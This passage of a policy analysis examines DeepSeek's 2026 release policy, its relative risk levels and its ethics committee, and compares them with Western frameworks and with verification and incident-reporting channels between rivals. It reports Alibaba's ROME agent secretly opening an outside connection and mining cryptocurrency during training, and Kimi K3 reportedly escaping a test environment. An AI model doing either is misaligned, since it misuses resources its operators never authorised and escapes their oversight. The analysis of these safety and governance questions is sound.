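DeepSeek also decides separately whether to release a model's weights for download, so permission to offer a model on its website or through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, does not extend to the weights. Exame quotes DeepSeek as writing that the question is seldom whether to release a model, but through which channel and on what conditions. DeepSeek may therefore still offer the public a model through its own servers when the weights are too dangerous to release.

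### Tests without filters

DeepSeek tests every model it considers for open release without the filters that protect its online service, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Suppose the chatbot on DeepSeek's website blocks 99 of 100 requests for attack code, but 60 of those blocks come from a filter on the server. Someone who downloads the model would get help with 61 of the requests, while a test of the website would find only one.

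Testers who switch off the filters still don't reproduce everything an attacker can do. In the example, the model itself refuses the other 39 requests because DeepSeek trained it to, and a skilled user can often undo that training. To measure the worst case, testers would have to retrain the model to stop refusing before testing it.

DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Liu says, for example, that a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to do so poses a different risk from one that deceives them regularly. The distinction is useful for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, but much less useful for misuse of open weights, since a criminal can change the tendencies of a downloaded copy.

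### A company that stays six months behind

Defining the levels relative to other companies' models has an odd consequence, which the table below illustrates with made-up scores for cyber ability. A model that scores 60 can take over a typical hospital's network by itself. In this example, the best closed model gains 10 points every six months, and DeepSeek reaches each score six months later.

| Date | Best closed model | Strongest open-weight model already available | DeepSeek's new model | DeepSeek's level |
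|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 60 | 45 | 50 | L2 |
| Mid-2027 | 70 | 55 | 60 | L2 |
| Early 2028 | 80 | 65 | 70 | L2 |
| Mid-2028 | 90 | 85 | 80 | L1 |

DeepSeek's models can attack a hospital from mid-2027 on, but none reaches L3, because the best closed models have always advanced further by then. A company that stays behind the frontier therefore never has to document the margin of safety, however dangerous its models are in absolute terms.

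The objection is only partly right, because L2 also requires an analysis of the red lines. If one of DeepSeek's red lines is that a model must not be able to take over a hospital's network unaided, the committee should refuse to release the mid-2027 model, which would stop a dangerous release without using L3. But the burden of proof is higher at L3, because the weights stay private unless DeepSeek can document a margin below the red line. Under L2, the committee can approve a model that it considers just below the line.

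The last row of the table is more worrying. By mid-2028, another company has released an open model that scores 85 points. DeepSeek's new model is 20 points past the level at which it can attack a hospital, yet it falls back to L1, where DeepSeek requires neither the red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. The ordinary safety assessment might still catch the problem, but DeepSeek would have dropped its strictest checks for a more dangerous model.

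DeepSeek could reply that the dangerous capabilities are already public by then, so releasing a weaker copy adds little risk. That argument is reasonable for one release, but if every company follows the same rule, a single careless release lowers the requirements for all the others.

The argument also doesn't account for price. V4 Pro didn't get as far as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 in the simulated network attack, so under the new policy it would have been at L1 for cyberattacks if DeepSeek had released it after those two. Yet hackers preferred DeepSeek's models, partly because they were cheap. A weaker model can add a lot of risk if many more people can afford to run it.

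Relative levels have advantages. DeepSeek can run the same tests on its own model and an existing one and compare the results, without knowing exactly how much ability would lead to a catastrophe. Relative levels also direct the most attention to models that could do something no other model can. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's lines stay fixed when a competitor releases a model, but somebody has to decide where to draw them, and the laboratory's researchers could not say with confidence whether most models had crossed the yellow line for biology.

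A company could combine the two approaches. DeepSeek could keep its levels and add a fixed limit for each area. For example, any model that completes a given network attack in at least three of ten attempts would count as L3, whatever other companies have released. That would remove both problems in the table.

### What DeepSeek decides for itself

DeepSeek's red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage, according to Actualno's report on the document. DeepSeek also chooses which models to compare its own with. If it counts models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organisations, as part of the frontier, its own models will reach L3 later than if it counts only models that anyone can use.

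The margin of safety is equally open to interpretation. Suppose a new model takes over a simulated network in three of ten attempts. One committee member may think the red line is a model that succeeds most of the time, which leaves a comfortable margin. Another may point out that an attacker can try ten times. DeepSeek has to record its conclusion, but only internally, so outsiders can't see which view prevailed or why.

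DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. The mix of departments should help it notice different kinds of problems, but all the regular members work for DeepSeek, and some of them presumably want the product to launch on time. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep to rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Chinese law requires ethics committees, so having one is weak evidence of how seriously DeepSeek takes the committee's work.

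Western frameworks have similar weaknesses. The FLI's reviewers say that many lack measurable thresholds and independent audits, and they want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its safety advisers. They also report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about what competitors do. DeepSeek likewise makes its precautions depend on other companies.

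The levels also apply only to models that DeepSeek offers to others, as downloads or online. They do not cover models that its engineers use only in-house, although the company describes its policy as covering a model's whole life. The levels would therefore do nothing to prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. This is its one promise that outsiders can check. UK AISI or Fangcun can compare DeepSeek's results with their own if the next card gives the model's level in each of the four areas and the tests behind it. If the card is similar to V3.2's, outsiders will see little change from the policy.

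DeepSeek's failing grade for its framework predates this policy. The policy specifies risks, tests, levels, an approval procedure and a condition for withholding a model, which resolves the FLI's complaint that the company had published nothing. It is stronger than the Alliance's 2024 pledge because DeepSeek could, in principle, block a release under it, though the company has not yet named a model that it blocked.

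### When something goes wrong

Companies can disclose the results of their safety tests, flaws in other people's software, and incidents in which a model did harm or escaped its limits. Chinese developers have disclosed a little of each, often in places where few people look.

Chinese developers make some of their frankest admissions about risk in technical papers. In their paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that users could manipulate the model into producing dangerous content, and that its better reasoning could make harmful plans more practical. They also warned that further training could remove a public model's protections. The reasoning behind the December 2026 policy is similar.

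In a paper posted at the end of 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba described an incident involving an agent called ROME. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers compared the times of the alarms with the agent's records and found that the agent had caused the traffic. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no task had called for either.

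This account is useful to other developers because it describes what the agent did and how the researchers noticed. But it is a short passage in a long paper about training methods, so a security team at another company could easily have missed it. An incident report would state when the event happened, which systems it affected and what the company changed afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic published such reports about their incidents in the summer of 2026.

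Chinese companies are legally required to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The public sometimes learns of an incident from someone other than the developer, as it did when Kimi K3 reportedly got out of a test environment in 2026.

Z.ai's decision to withdraw its list of vulnerabilities and send later findings to state databases shows how little freedom a company may have to decide what it discloses. Withholding such a list can be reasonable because attackers read it too, and many security researchers tell the software maker first and wait for a fix. But Z.ai had said that all the flaws on its list were already known, so withdrawing it protected very little.

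Z.ai privately warned some organisations before it released GLM-5.3, which is probably the most useful thing a developer can do for them. But a software maker that got no warning can't tell whether GLM-5.3 found no flaw in its product or found one that Z.ai reported only to a Chinese database.

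## Whether sharing would change what companies do

DeepSeek's release policy closely resembles a Western safety framework, and nothing suggests that a Western company helped to write it. If DeepSeek already gets these ideas without help, sharing can only matter where a company lacks something else, such as a good test, a timely warning or a reason for others to believe its results.

### Seven things a developer could share

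The risk of sharing depends on what a developer shares. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers of joint safety research between rivals. Such research could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper argues that protocols, which include safety frameworks, and methods for verifying claims are easier to work on together than shared infrastructure and model evaluations.

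They deliberately left the specific benefits of each area for later work, so their ranking doesn't show whether the safer kinds of cooperation are worth the effort. The table below divides sharing into narrower categories and adds a rough judgement of the gain.

| What a developer shares | Gain in safety | What it could reveal or enable | Whether others can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework texts | Small, since most are already public | Almost nothing | They can see that a company has a policy, but not that it follows it |
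| Threshold definitions | Moderate, because results become comparable | Little, unless a threshold describes a route to a weapon | Partly, by testing released models |
| Test methods | Large for a developer with weak tests | Ways to get the most out of a model, and a score to train towards | Partly, by repeating the tests on released models |
| Hazardous test content | Moderate to large for a developer without its own specialists | Knowledge that helps to build a weapon | Hardly, because nobody can prove that no copy leaked |
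| Protective techniques | Large for hosted models, smaller for open weights | Better products, and hints for getting round the protection | Partly, by attacking the released model |
| Incident warnings | Large if they arrive quickly | Weaknesses that the sender hasn't repaired yet | They can confirm a warning, but not that the sender passed on every incident |
| Joint testing | Large, because both sides trust the result | Access to models and computer systems | Yes for the model under test, no for any other |

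Sharing test methods can reveal how to make models more capable, a risk that is easy to overlook. Researchers found that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Evaluators use such techniques to measure the best a model can do, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have this one in their standing instructions. An evaluator who explains how to get the best hacking performance out of a model is also explaining how to build a better hacking model. Tests of how a model behaves in different languages are much less risky in this way. They also need people from several countries, since a model may refuse a request in English but comply with it in Chinese.

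Testers might not have to show developers their hazardous questions. The tester could load the questions onto a sealed computer, the developer could load the model, and only the score would come out. Early trials suggest that this setup can keep test data private, but both sides would have to trust whoever built the computer.

Safety techniques can also improve a product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse requests for poison recipes, and it also makes the model a better assistant. A company that shares its best version of the method helps a competitor make its model both safer and more useful.

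The United States solved a similar problem in the early 1960s by giving the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks for nuclear weapons. These early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The nearest equivalents in AI are probably procedures, such as rules for who must approve a release and how quickly a company must warn people its model has endangered.

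Procedures also carry a political risk. States and companies often shape international standards to favour their own industry, and Bucknall and colleagues mention Chinese firms that pushed telecom standards through an international body to their advantage. They consider this the exception, but any negotiator would be tempted by a threshold that covers a competitor's model but not their own.

### Where DeepSeek's policy came from

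The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a good test of whether ideas already spread across borders. Independent experts drafted it, and it came out on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The table compares its main terms with those of DeepSeek's policy, as 刘 describes them.

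| Subject | EU Code of Practice | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Lower barriers for attackers, or greater damage | Lower barriers for attackers |
| Manipulation | Distorting people's behaviour or beliefs, for example through persuasion or deception | Manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale, for example through persuasion or deception |
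| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | People may be unable to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model |
| Where risk comes from | Capabilities, tendencies, and the tools and settings a model has | Capabilities, tendencies, available resources and the setting |

Any group of experts might list cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that overlap is weak evidence. The wording on loss of control is stronger evidence because the same three ideas appear in the same order. Manipulation is also a less obvious risk to include. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, although Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

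The vocabulary is also mixed. 每日经济新闻, a Chinese business daily, quotes DeepSeek as saying that people usually call these dangers "systemic" or "frontier" risks. "Systemic" comes from European law, and American companies prefer "frontier".

No press account of the policy says that it refers to the Code. One of them, an unchecked AI-generated article on Sina's finance site, says that DeepSeek drew on version 2.0 of the Chinese framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and names no other source. Such an article is poor evidence, but the claim is plausible. It would also explain why the policy leaves out nuclear risks, since Concordia AI's own risk ratings cover biology and chemistry but not nuclear weapons.

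Imitation, then, explains the content of DeepSeek's policy quite well. DeepSeek's staff may have read the Code, or they may have picked up its language from METR's template or from Chinese researchers who had read it. In each case, the language reached them because somebody had published it. But imitation doesn't explain why DeepSeek published its policy when it did. By then, the Code had been public for almost 17 months and the first Western frameworks for three years.

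Access to the European market is a weaker explanation. Signing the Code would be the simplest way for DeepSeek to show that it wants to comply, but no Chinese company was among the first signatories in August 2025. Tencent instead excludes use in the European Union in its licences for several Hunyuan models.

DeepSeek's committee would also fit the Code badly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the four separate responsibilities that signatories must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that the work is sound. In a bank, the board oversees risk, the head of lending owns the risk of bad loans, a risk department monitors them, and auditors check everyone. At DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global, one committee both oversees the policy and carries it out, and nobody in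 the published structure has the auditor's job.

Chinese policy best explains the timing and the committee. The ethics rules of April 2026 require such a committee. The third version of the national safety framework appeared in September, and the draft export controls followed in October. Actualno describes DeepSeek's policy as a direct result of the changed attitude in China, and considers the September framework a main cause of that change.

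A similar coincidence occurred a year earlier, in September 2025. In the same week that DeepSeek's researchers warned in *Nature* about the misuse of public models, a Chinese standards body cautioned that open release would "widen their impact and complicate repairs", tech360.tv reports. The South China Morning Post also linked DeepSeek's private tests that year to Beijing's efforts to make the industry more aware of severe risks.

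These explanations are compatible. Most likely, Chinese policy gave DeepSeek a reason to write something, and DeepSeek then borrowed from what was available. A Western company that wants to influence the next document of this kind would therefore do better to publish good material before a Chinese regulator acts than to approach DeepSeek directly. It is also much easier to show that a company imitated a text than that it changed its conduct. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 even though, as far as anyone knew that summer, it had not published a framework, while MiniMax promised one in Seoul and missed the deadline.

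### Whether the frameworks are worth copying

A Chinese company that copied a typical Western framework would get a rather poor one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies with what risk managers expect in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria and backed each of the 780 scores with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

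Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The table also gives the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
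| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

To earn full marks, a company would first state how much risk it will accept, say a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. It would then choose a measure of the model's abilities, such as the share of steps in a laboratory protocol that the model can correct. If the model corrected more than half, say, the safeguards would have to stop 999 of 1,000 attempts by skilled testers. The company would also have to show why these two thresholds keep the risk below one in 10,000, and pause if the safeguards fell short.

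No company comes close to this. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most said almost nothing about how they would find dangers not yet on their lists. On loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do.

Many of the important promises also contain phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Under Californian law, the state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer vague promises, which a foreign company would reproduce if it copied the text.

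Several of the twelve measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. DeepSeek's levels have the same weakness, but Western companies can't credibly criticize it for that, whether or not it got the idea from the West.

One reason not to take the scores too literally is that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped develop the standard it applied. The scores show whether a commitment is in the document, not whether the company keeps it or whether it would work. A new industry will also look bad next to aviation, which had decades of accidents to learn from. But the combined score of 51 percent uses only commitments that some AI company has already made, so it is hard to dismiss as unrealistic.

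Governance has the most room for improvement. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. These arrangements are easy to copy because they need no scarce chips and reveal nothing about how to train a model. DeepSeek, whose committee oversees its own work, would benefit from an internal audit department. If Western companies want to share something useful at little risk, a collection of the best governance clauses would probably be a better choice than any one company's framework.

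### Anthropic's pause pledge

Companies can also withdraw a commitment after others have copied it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when a new version of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promises roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

Anthropic's stated reason, the collective action problem, is a serious argument. But every other developer can use it too, and it is most useful to those that are behind. A company seven months behind the frontier never has a significant lead, so a pause clause that applies only to a developer with such a lead would never bind it. A Chinese company that had copied Anthropic's policy in 2025 would now have a stricter pledge than Anthropic does.

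Since then, Anthropic has been more cautious than its text requires. According to 刘, it postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safety measures, and OpenAI said in November that it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards. These delays are better evidence of caution than a pledge would have been, but a competitor in Beijing can't base its plans on them because neither company has promised to do the same next time.

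The weakened pledge therefore supports both sides of the argument over sharing. It makes Western frameworks a less impressive example, and it gives sceptics in China a reason to see them as promises that companies keep only until doing so becomes burdensome. But it also supports the view that companies will bind themselves only if others do too, and for that they need some way to tell whether the others are complying.

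### What an outsider can check

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check much of what it reports about the model. Suppose a DeepSeek model card says a new model succeeds at a standard network attack 5 percent of the time. UK AISI downloads the model, runs the attack 20 times and succeeds six times. If the true rate were 5 percent, six or more successes would occur only about three times in 10,000. Either the card is wrong or UK AISI elicited more of the model's ability than DeepSeek's testers did, and the public should know in either case. Researchers can also search the model's internal calculations for signs that it recognises a test, and try to suppress those signs.

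But nobody can tell from the weights whether the ethics committee met before the release, what it read, or whether DeepSeek ran its cyber tests in October or in the week after the launch.

A hosted model is harder to check because testers see only the answers and can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. The company can also change the model at any time. The Straits Times reports that Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek through the public interface from 4 to 25 October. On 17 October, DeepSeek released the version that Fangcun was assessing. DeepSeek announced its switch from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, but a company that wanted to mislead testers could send their accounts to a better-behaved model without telling anyone.

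When a company never releases a model, outsiders can check almost nothing. They have to rely on leaks, accidents that reach other people's computers, or evaluators the company lets in. Yet the promises about loss of control matter most for these models, since a model may be dangerous while only the company's engineers and agents use it. Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for evaluators would help. No Chinese developer has made a similar offer, and an American evaluator in DeepSeek's offices, or a Chinese one in Anthropic's, would worry both governments.

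Technical methods may one day help check what companies say they do. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verification from investigation. An investigator tries to find out what data a company used to train a model, whereas a verifier only confirms or refutes the company's own statement about that data. The verifier needs to learn much less, which makes verification more acceptable to rivals.

In rough outline, one proposal has the developer save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the data used between copies. The verifier picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training, and compares the results with the saved copies. If the developer has falsified 5 percent of the intervals, checking 60 of them will find at least one false interval about 95 percent of the time.

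This does not rule out a second, undeclared model that the developer trained elsewhere. To do that, the verifier would have to account for all the developer's chips, including any it rents abroad. There are designs for chips that record how much computing they do, but the work is at an early stage, and the chips would have to resist tampering by their owners. Inspectors could visit data centres instead, but they might learn how a centre protects its machines, which its owner would not want a foreign government to know.

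The Open Skies Treaty, an arms control agreement, offers a partial answer. It lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified cameras of limited sharpness. The cameras can show troop movements but not details as fine as the text of a document. An AI equivalent might be a device that reports only how many chips are running. If engineers from both countries built it, each side would fear that the other had hidden a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying anyone who finds a flaw.

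For the next few years, a realistic agreement between American and Chinese companies would probably cover the models they release. An agreement to slow the development of unreleased models, which Amodei wants most, is the hardest to check.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments may be able to share some things that companies can't. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had little working contact compared with researchers in the two countries. Chinese researchers have been the largest group of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

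On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement a day later called the exchange the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned the next exchange for November at the latest.

The incident channel is the more promising part, because a warning can help the other side at once and doesn't require either side to slow down. It only works if the two governments agree on what counts as an incident. Alibaba's ROME agent mined cryptocurrency during training but is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company. An American official might want to hear about it as an early sign of loss of control, while a Chinese official might regard it as a company's internal matter. The governments also need reporting deadlines.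 METR's August 2025 framework text sets them by severity, so that a company reports the worst incidents first.

A hotline also carries only what each government decides to send. The Chinese authorities receive reports of serious incidents from their companies, so they may have more to pass on than the Americans expect, but they have a record of keeping such reports to themselves. Washington would be reluctant to describe an unrepaired weakness in an American model to a government whose hackers might exploit it. The first real warning from either side will show more about whether the channel works than meetings do.

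### The network of testing institutes

Governments with AI safety institutes compare their methods through an international network that began in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In a pilot exercise, the members tested models using Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

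China can still use the testing tools from outside the network. Inspect is free to download, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used it. But Chinese institutes miss the discussions about how to run a test. Two laboratories can use the same software on the same model and get different results because one allows ten attempts and the other allows one, or because only one lets the model search the web. Published policies seldom include such details.

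China's absence also means that members test Chinese models without Chinese institutes taking part. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, the findings they published came from two Western government bodies. If a Chinese institute had run the same tests, it could have confirmed or disputed the results, and Moonshot would have found it harder to dismiss them if it had wanted to.

Full membership is unlikely while Washington treats Chinese AI as a threat. A smaller step would be to invite Chinese institutes to exercises on topics with little military value. Bucknall and colleagues suggest work on the reliability of tests, such as how to tell whether a model saw the questions during training. That would be useful to everybody and would give Chinese and Western testers some practice in agreeing on a result.

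### What European law can demand

Apart from a ban, the European Union has more direct power over Chinese developers than the United States does. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's binding duties.

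The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. As adopted, the Act presumes such risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. DeepSeek's R1 is built on V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. R1 therefore fell below the threshold even though it had alarmed Washington, and Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that policymakers were considering changing the threshold.

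Chinese models have grown since. ChinaTalk reported that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations by October 2026, which would be about twice the European threshold. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

These powers work best against a company that sells a service in Europe. If Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max to German customers, the Commission can ask for its risk assessment, have experts test it, and eventually bar it from the market. The Commission has much less power over a company that only publishes weights. It could order DeepSeek to withdraw a model, but that would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. A fine is also hard to collect from a company with no offices or bank accounts in Europe.

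European law could still change what Chinese companies do before a release. A developer that wants European customers has to prepare a risk assessment for the Commission, so it saves time and money by using the tests, thresholds and governance clauses that Western companies can share.
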